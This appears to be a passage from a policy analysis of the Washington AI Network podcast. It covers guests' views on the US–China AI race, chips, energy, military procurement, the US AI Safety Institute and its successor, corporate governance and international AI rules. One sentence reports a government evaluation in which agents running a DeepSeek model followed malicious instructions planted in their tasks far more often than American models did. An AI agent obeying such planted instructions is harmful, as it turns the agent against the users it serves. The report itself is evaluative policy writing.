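Meta had a clear interest in the conversation. According to WHC Insider's *Washington AI Network's 2nd Annual TGAIFriday Lunch Unveils Space Llama* (2025), it presented the lunch where Haddad recorded the episode and used the event to unveil Space Llama and show off its smart glasses. Fanelli was a potential customer rather than a seller, but he made his case for open models at an event sponsored by one of their main developers.

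Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, preferred to buy the most advanced commercial models and tailor them to military missions. He told Haddad in August 2025 that competing with industry would be "bad for taxpayers" (Washington AI Network, *Army CTO Alex Miller Challenges Industry*, 2025). He saw America's advantage in innovation as the key to deterring China. His view assumes that American companies will stay ahead and that the Army can adopt their products before rivals catch up.

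Miller said the Army had written its requirements for a new command system in about three pages, then spent a year letting soldiers try the technology and give feedback. He wanted this to become the normal process rather than a workaround.

His approach also gives companies some power over how the Army uses AI. In early 2026, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If the Army built its own models, it would avoid such disputes, but it would spend much more and probably end up with worse models.

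Miller's most urgent example was the use of drones in the war in Europe. He called them "airborne IEDs", or flying homemade bombs, and wanted AI to detect their signals, identify them and trigger countermeasures in real time. He also hoped to run language models on soldiers' smart glasses, phones and vehicles. He praised the new GPT-5 for its efficiency, but it runs in data centres. A soldier without a reliable connection would need a smaller model that runs on the device, more like Space Llama.

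### Chips, power and factories

Cheap drones also raise the question of who can manufacture them in large numbers. In July 2025 Haddad interviewed founders of companies backed by the investment firm General Catalyst. Evan Beard, whose company makes robotic arms, claimed that parts cost ten times as much to make in the United States as in China. Cameron McCord, whose company sells software for testing hardware, cited Admiral Philip Davidson and 2027, according to WHC Insider (2025). Davidson, then the US commander in the Pacific, warned in 2021 that China might move against Taiwan within six years. Both founders were describing problems their products were meant to solve.

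Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, wanted the United States to build more computing power. His October 2025 episode lasted ten minutes and was mostly keynote highlights, so he had little time to argue for this. He announced a partnership with Nokia on 6G networks and a plan with the Department of Energy to build seven AI supercomputers.

The account from Washington AI Network (2025) does not mention China, but Huang spoke of a race elsewhere at the same conference. *Nvidia's D.C. moment* (Axios, 2025) quotes him as saying "The race is on." *Nvidia hosts AI event in Washington, highlighting Trump administration's key role* (Combs, 2025) reports that he also wanted Trump to succeed "so America can win".

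NVIDIA gains when governments treat computing power as a measure of national strength, because it sells the chips. It also wants to sell them to China, and Combs noted that Huang had lobbied Trump for exemptions from export restrictions. Huang has argued that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Opponents argue that the sales give China the computing power it needs to catch up.

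Bajraktari had described export controls as one way to protect America's lead. If they hurt American chip makers, he wanted the government to buy the unsold chips and give them to universities. Both his approach and Huang's would find buyers for NVIDIA's chips, but only Huang's would allow sales to China. In December 2025 Trump moved towards Huang's position by announcing that NVIDIA could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China.

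Maureen Hinman, a former US trade official who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, thought the bigger obstacles were energy, minerals and permits. "The real AI race isn't about algorithms," she told Haddad in an interview at SCSP's 2026 expo. She estimated that the United States would need 800 to 1,000 more 100-megawatt power plants by 2030, according to Washington AI Network's *Silverado Policy Accelerator Executive Chair Maureen Hinman*.

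That adds up to 80 to 100 gigawatts. The country added roughly 50 gigawatts of generating capacity in each of 2024 and 2025, so the total is less daunting than the number of plants suggests. But most of the recent additions were solar panels and batteries. Hinman wanted round-the-clock power from nuclear, hydroelectric, geothermal and carbon-capturing gas plants, which generally take longer to build. She also predicted that fusion would be commercially viable within five years, but even if she is right, it could arrive too late to meet her 2030 target.

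Hinman saw mineral processing as a greater weakness than mining. She said China had 75% to 98% of the world's processing capacity for some materials, such as graphite. China's 2025 restrictions on rare earth exports, which disrupted carmakers abroad, support her general point that China can use this position as leverage. She also wanted the United States to recycle more used electronics at home rather than send them to China, where companies recover the materials.

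Hinman's more radical proposal was to abolish the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. She argued that other environmental laws already cover the harm, and complained of reviews lasting eight years. But laws on air and water pollution don't generally require agencies to compare alternatives or consider a project's combined effects. In 2023, Congress also set a two-year deadline for the most detailed reviews, although agencies can extend it. Her complaint about delay is therefore a stronger case for faster reviews than for abolishing the law.

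She acknowledged that a data centre might employ only 20 to 50 people, but expected other businesses to move in to use the new power and water supplies. This depends on the data centre leaving enough for them, and communities that oppose these projects often fear it won't.

Hinman's organisation promotes American competitiveness in areas such as energy and critical minerals, so she unsurprisingly put them at the centre of the race. Her account still fills a gap in Huang's, because more chips are of little use without the electricity to run them.

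Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, focused more on how factories would use AI. In August 2026 he argued that the United States could not rebuild its industry with as many workers per factory as it once had. He expected automation to create different, higher-value jobs rather than fewer, provided companies trained their workers, according to Washington AI Network.

Busch also argued that factory AI must be deterministic, meaning it produces the same result every time. His main example was a Siemens agent that writes control code for industrial robots. A chatbot-like system can vary its answers, but once engineers have approved the code it writes, the robot can run the same code every time. Busch said more than 100 customers were using the agent.

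Busch disagreed with NVIDIA about what kind of robots factories need, and each man's view suited his company's products. Deepu Talla, who runs NVIDIA's robotics business, had told Haddad in September 2025 that humanoids could be the "largest opportunity for humanity". Busch said his manufacturing staff would rather "take the legs away", because wheels work better on a flat floor.

Siemens sells automation equipment, so it would profit from the kind of reindustrialisation Busch recommended. The network's account of his interview, like its account of Huang's, doesn't mention China, where Siemens has a large business. China already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, so automation could make American factories more competitive without helping them catch up with China's.

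### Guests who wanted to engage China

Some guests questioned parts of the race argument. Coughlin, for example, rejected the idea that regulation would give China the lead. Several European guests accepted the rivalry but saw reasons to work with China.

In February 2025, Ben Brake, a German digital policy official, discussed China as both a competitor and a key partner. Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, thought the United States had started with a lead and that competition would continue. She told Haddad in December 2024 that countries could still agree on projects that benefit everyone.

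André Loesekrug-Pietri, who chairs the Joint European Disruptive Initiative (JEDI), went further that month and warned of the danger of not engaging China on AI. Washington AI Network's *André Loesekrug-Pietri, Chairman of the Joint European Disruptive Initiative (JEDI)* (2024) reports the warning but not his reasons. JEDI's planned competition to measure how much carbon farmland stores suggests one possible reason, since a worldwide measurement would be much less useful without China.

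Loesekrug-Pietri also didn't want AI to become a technology "reserved for those countries who are energy rich", and he wanted Europe to make it less dependent on abundant energy. Hinman saw abundant energy as a way for the United States to win. If Europe succeeded, the power stations Hinman wanted would matter less in the AI race.

Loesekrug-Pietri did not oppose military competition, however, and wanted liberal democracies to shape new technologies rather than let others set the agenda. He brought Jean-Paul Paloméros, a retired French general and JEDI board member, who argued that an enemy who believes you are superior is already beaten. Paloméros admired Ukraine's ability to build more than two million drones a year, but insisted that human commanders must make the decisions and help develop the AI tools they use.

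Loesekrug-Pietri later appeared on Episode 96 of SCSP's podcast, *NatSec Tech*, and called for Western militaries to buy technology in days and weeks rather than years. He and Bajraktari wanted much the same thing, at least on procurement.

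## AI safety, standards and international rules

Guests on the podcast have used the word "safety" to mean different things. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, talked most about testing whether an advanced model could help someone launch a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. Pinterest's executives meant the safety of teenagers who use their app. Miriam Vogel talked about company governance, the internal rules and checks that determine how a firm uses AI. A policy that helps with one of these problems may not help with the others. For example, an age limit won't stop a model from explaining how to make a toxin, and a model can still reject loan applicants unfairly after passing every weapons test.

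### Kelly and the US AI Safety Institute

Haddad interviewed Kelly for episode 27 on 12 August 2024, before an audience at the Johns Hopkins University Bloomberg Center. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and Kelly had spent about six months building its staff. Haddad began by asking the audience to give the Biden administration an A plus for meeting the deadlines in its AI executive order. Some of her later questions were harder, and the audience asked several of the best ones.

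Kelly needed companies' consent to test their models. She was negotiating with "all the leading labs", including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and expected testing to start that autumn, according to the Washington AI Network (2024) transcript. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements 17 days later, but Meta wasn't part of the announcement. The institute and its British counterpart tested one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic before the end of the year.

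The institute had also just published draft guidance on the misuse of "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models powerful enough to do serious harm as well as good. Under the draft, developers would work out how someone might misuse a model, measure the risk and track incidents after release. They would also publish information about this work so that outside researchers could check it. Biden's executive order, by contrast, required developers to report test results only to the government.

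Kelly thought the draft guidance asked for more openness than most of the big companies offered. It was voluntary, so they could ignore it. She planned to finish it by the end of the year, but the institute issued a second draft in January 2025 instead. The testing and the guidance dealt mainly with what a model could do and how its developer behaved. Coughlin's later know-your-customer proposal was about who could buy access.

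The draft covered AI-generated sexual abuse images as well as weapons and cyberattacks, because Kelly wanted the institute to deal with harms people already faced. Chuck Ng, an investor in the audience, asked how to prepare for AI that might surpass human intelligence. In her answer, Kelly added privacy, bias and discrimination to the list of harms. She said it was "really hard to say" which way the technology would go and that the government's job was to keep up. She did not discuss whether people could lose control of such a system.

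Sumi Somaskanda of BBC News asked about deepfakes and whether companies' transparency would extend to the sources of their training data. Kelly answered only the question about deepfakes before Haddad moved on to Congress.

Kelly's central claim was that "safety enables trust, which enables adoption, which enables innovation". This is most convincing where mistakes could do serious harm. A hospital is unlikely to buy a diagnostic tool that its doctors don't trust, and Kelly argued that a major failure would hold back the whole industry. But ChatGPT, which she called the fastest-growing consumer product of all time, became popular before her institute existed, so many people evidently adopt AI without waiting for a government test.

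Her claim also doesn't account for cases where safety and speed conflict. If a test reveals a dangerous fault, the developer may have to delay a release while a rival goes ahead. An institute that relies on voluntary cooperation has little power in that situation. When Haddad suggested that Kelly was both the industry's partner and its watchdog, Kelly said she "wouldn't quite put it that way". She was more direct when Naomi Moskowitz, a new government technologist, asked about official approvals like those for medicines, telling her, "We are not a regulator."

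Mohar Chatterjee of POLITICO raised the risk that a new president might undo the institute's work, which was its biggest weakness. Kelly replied that parts of AI safety were "truly bipartisan" and pointed to the Future of AI Innovation Act, from Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell. The bill would have formally authorised the institute (Washington AI Network, *U.S. AI Safety Institute’s Elizabeth Kelly on U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation*, 2024). A Senate committee approved it, but it lapsed in January 2025, so the next administration could remake the institute without asking Congress.

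### The Center for AI Safety's launch

Episode 28 came out 12 days after the Kelly interview but was recorded in July, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies large-scale risks from AI, was holding a reception on Capitol Hill to launch its work in Washington. The center was already known for a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the statement.

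Representative French Hill, a Republican, gave the opening remarks. CNN's Pamela Brown then interviewed Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, about how Congress should ensure responsible AI development. Afterward, she led a panel with the center's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, and Jaan Tallinn, a member of its board and the founding engineer of Skype. More than 100 people attended, according to Washington AI Network's *Center for AI Safety hosts DC launch event* (2024). The four other serving members of Congress on its list of notable guests were all Democrats.

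According to its description, Washington AI Network's *Sen. Brian Schatz, Rep. French Hill, Center for AI Safety* (2024) covered government oversight, competitive pressure on AI companies, and national and global security. The description doesn't attribute particular arguments to the speakers, but their work outside the podcast gives a good idea of where they stood.

Hendrycks had argued in 2023 that competition could push companies to release systems before they were safe, and to hand more and more decisions to AI to avoid falling behind. Tallinn had signed an open letter that year calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, though he had a financial stake in that work as an early investor in Anthropic. The two politicians had worked on more immediate problems. Schatz had proposed labels for AI-generated content with Republican John Kennedy, and Hill had helped lead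 a House working group on AI in finance and housing.

If Hendrycks is right about competition, voluntary testing will be least reliable when companies are closest to building something dangerous. The center's political arm was then backing California's SB 1047, a binding alternative that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

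A law in one state or country also can't restrain competitors elsewhere. Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang addressed this problem in a March 2025 paper. They expected rival states to deter one another from racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Such threats could slow a reckless government, but they could also start a conflict if one side misjudged what the other was building.

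The Center for AI Safety has since moved closer to the national security world. In June 2026 it appointed Devin Kim, formerly of Elon Musk's xAI, as president. It also set up a Washington organisation, the Frontier Security Institute, to connect AI developers with security agencies, according to the center's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026).

### From safety institute to standards center

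Kelly left the government in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. On 3 June the Trump administration announced that her old institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke about the change at AI Honors, the Washington AI Network's first black-tie gala.

Lutnick told the guests that the center would be a place where people "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards", according to Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He "expanded on" an announcement from earlier in the day, according to a fuller account of the evening by Washington AI Network (2025), although the first article's headline suggests that he broke the news there. He spent much of the speech on other matters, including foreign investment in data centres and the need for electricians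 and robot technicians.

The institute's new name suggested a sharper break than the two commerce secretaries' statements did. Kelly had quoted her commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, on driving American innovation, and had stressed that the institute was voluntary. The institute had never had the power to regulate developers, but Lutnick promised them trusted guidelines "without unnecessary regulation", in a press quotation that the Washington AI Network reproduced.

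In a larger change, the administration told the center to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and on threats from foreign AI systems. Bias and discrimination, which Kelly had included, were no longer priorities. The center also had to oppose foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome to American companies.

The center has continued to test models by agreement with their developers, and the model review that Trump ordered in June 2026 is also voluntary. In September 2025 the center published a comparison of American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The center has a duty to promote American AI and therefore an interest in this result, but other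 researchers can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the tests. In early 2026 the center also began work on security standards for AI agents.

### Governance and the companies

Vogel argued for company governance before the institute existed. In episode 2, in 2023, she warned that AI could discriminate in hiring, lending and medical diagnosis. She welcomed existing agencies' work on this and praised NIST's AI risk management framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing such problems. She called it one of the "most applauded government documents" she had seen, according to the Washington AI Network.

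By episode 64, in November 2025, Vogel had a new book, *Governing the Machine*, and was putting more weight on the business case for AI governance. According to the Washington AI Network, she linked poor governance to disappointing returns on AI, described a surge in lawsuits, and argued that trust in American brands could be the country's best asset in the global AI race. This is Kelly's argument about trust, applied to individual firms. It is more likely to persuade executives than an argument about discrimination, but it still relies on law, because companies fear lawsuits only if courts can hold them liable. Vogel's organisation, EqualAI, trains executives in AI governance, so she also has a professional interest in companies adopting it.

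Malik Ducard, Pinterest's chief content officer, and Jeff Harrell, a vice president of engineering at the company, spoke to Haddad in episode 66 in December 2025. They described limits on some features for minors and an AI assistant that handles only shopping and style. Pinterest was also working on detecting and labelling synthetic content and on letting users choose how much of it to see.

Ducard credited the safety measures with helping Pinterest grow and noted that Generation Z made up more than half of its users, according to Washington AI Network's *Pinterest Leaders on AI, Safety, and “Time Well Spent”* (2025). That figure shows that the limits haven't driven young people away, but young people may have come for other reasons. Pinterest's approach is also hard to copy, since a shopping assistant can refuse to discuss anything else, but people use a general chatbot because it will discuss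 almost anything.

The following month Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, called for baseline regulation of AI and social media. In Fortune's *The Napster phase of AI needs to end* (2026), he backed the App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores verify users' ages and obtain parents' consent. Parents would deal with only one system, and every app would work from the same information. The act would also put much of the burden on Apple and Google, which run the main app stores, rather than on companies such as Pinterest.

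Meta's Dina Powell McCormick and Andrew Bosworth were less specific in episode 74, in May 2026. They promoted a "people, not products" approach in which superintelligence would help everyone, such as small business owners, veterans and skilled trade workers, reach their potential, according to Washington AI Network's *Meta President Dina Powell McCormick and CTO Andrew Bosworth*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had been more cautious in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly, Fortune (2025) reported.

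Powell McCormick had used the same slogan when Mike Allen of Axios asked her about a jury's order that Meta pay $375 million over child safety violations. She said Meta was working hard to keep harmful content away from children and would appeal, and added, "I think back to people, not products", according to Mediaite's *Meta President Says US Needs New Workforce For AI*. The slogan was a weak answer to a question about a verdict on a product's effect on children.

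In Davos that January, eight days into the job, she also urged rival companies to work together and agree on "core values" so that AI would be as safe as it was productive, according to Axios' *Meta's Dina Powell McCormick calls for AI rivals to center "humanity"* (2026). At a Meta lunch in Washington in April, she spoke mostly about construction. She called for 250 gigawatts of power and 500,000 new electricians within two years, according to Austin's *Why Meta hired Dina Powell McCormick to help sell its vision* (2026).

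Washington AI Network's *Google’s Kent Walker on AI Standards, Quantum Breakthroughs, DeepSeek* paraphrases Walker as telling Haddad in April 2025 that global AI rules "must be unified". A company that operates almost everywhere would prefer one set of rules to dozens, but unified rules can be strict or weak. Walker later told Lawfare that he favoured "light-touch regulation" with standards and testing protocols that people could trust.

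He also wanted the government to buy AI faster and make AI infrastructure easier to build. He thought America's lead over China had shrunk from a couple of years to "a few months", according to Washington AI Network's *Google’s Kent Walker Calls for Unified Standards on AI* (2025). A government with so small a lead will hesitate to accept limits that its rival might ignore, which makes common rules harder to achieve.

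That July, Google said it would sign a voluntary European code of practice that helps developers comply with the European Union's AI Act, while Meta refused. Walker, who announced Google's decision, warned that European rules could slow AI development.

### International rules after Paris

Kelly had hoped that technical cooperation would lead to common tests. She told Haddad that institutes from several countries would meet in San Francisco, and they did in November 2024. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that delegates pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and non-consensual deepfakes and ran a joint test of a model in several languages. It does not list China among the delegations, though Kelly had described earlier talks with Chinese officials in Geneva as productive.

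She expected this work to feed into the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. By then Trump was president, and the American delegation included no staff from the safety institute, Reuters reported. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration, which France, China, India and dozens of other countries supported.

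Haddad made two episodes at the summit. In episode 44, Ina Fried of Axios described the arguments among leaders and executives over AI's risks and promise. Episode 45 focused more on harms that people already face. Its guests included Jim Steyer, founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, and Eli Sugarman, who discussed the launch of ROOST, a project that gives companies free tools for finding harmful content such as child abuse images. A small company can use such tools without an international treaty. The tools help much less with the dangers Kelly's institute tested for, and the Washington AI Network does not list those dangers among the subjects of either episode.

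Ben Brake, the German digital policy official, responded to Vance's criticism in episode 46, two weeks after the summit. He also discussed how Europe could power AI sustainably and what Germany's election meant for innovation. The previous August, Haddad had told Kelly that he and Anne Bouverot, France's AI envoy, "desperately" wanted the kind of innovation the United States had.

The dispute was partly about why Europe lacked it. Vance blamed regulation, but European companies also face expensive energy and have less venture capital. The European Commission later moved some way towards Vance's position, proposing in November 2025 to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules for general-purpose models had already taken effect that August.

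Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and Meta executive, wanted the United States to lead on international rules. He told Haddad in September 2025 that this was "the way to assert and extend American values" (Washington AI Network, 2025). He favoured a new multilateral approach and saw India as a "swing vote" between the American and Chinese camps. He also said Silicon Valley's leaders were "all united in wanting to win the race against China".

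Clegg's appeal to American values made sense with an administration that disliked foreign regulation. But the administration wanted other countries to use American technology and had shown little interest in asking them to follow American limits on it. A week after the episode was released, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.
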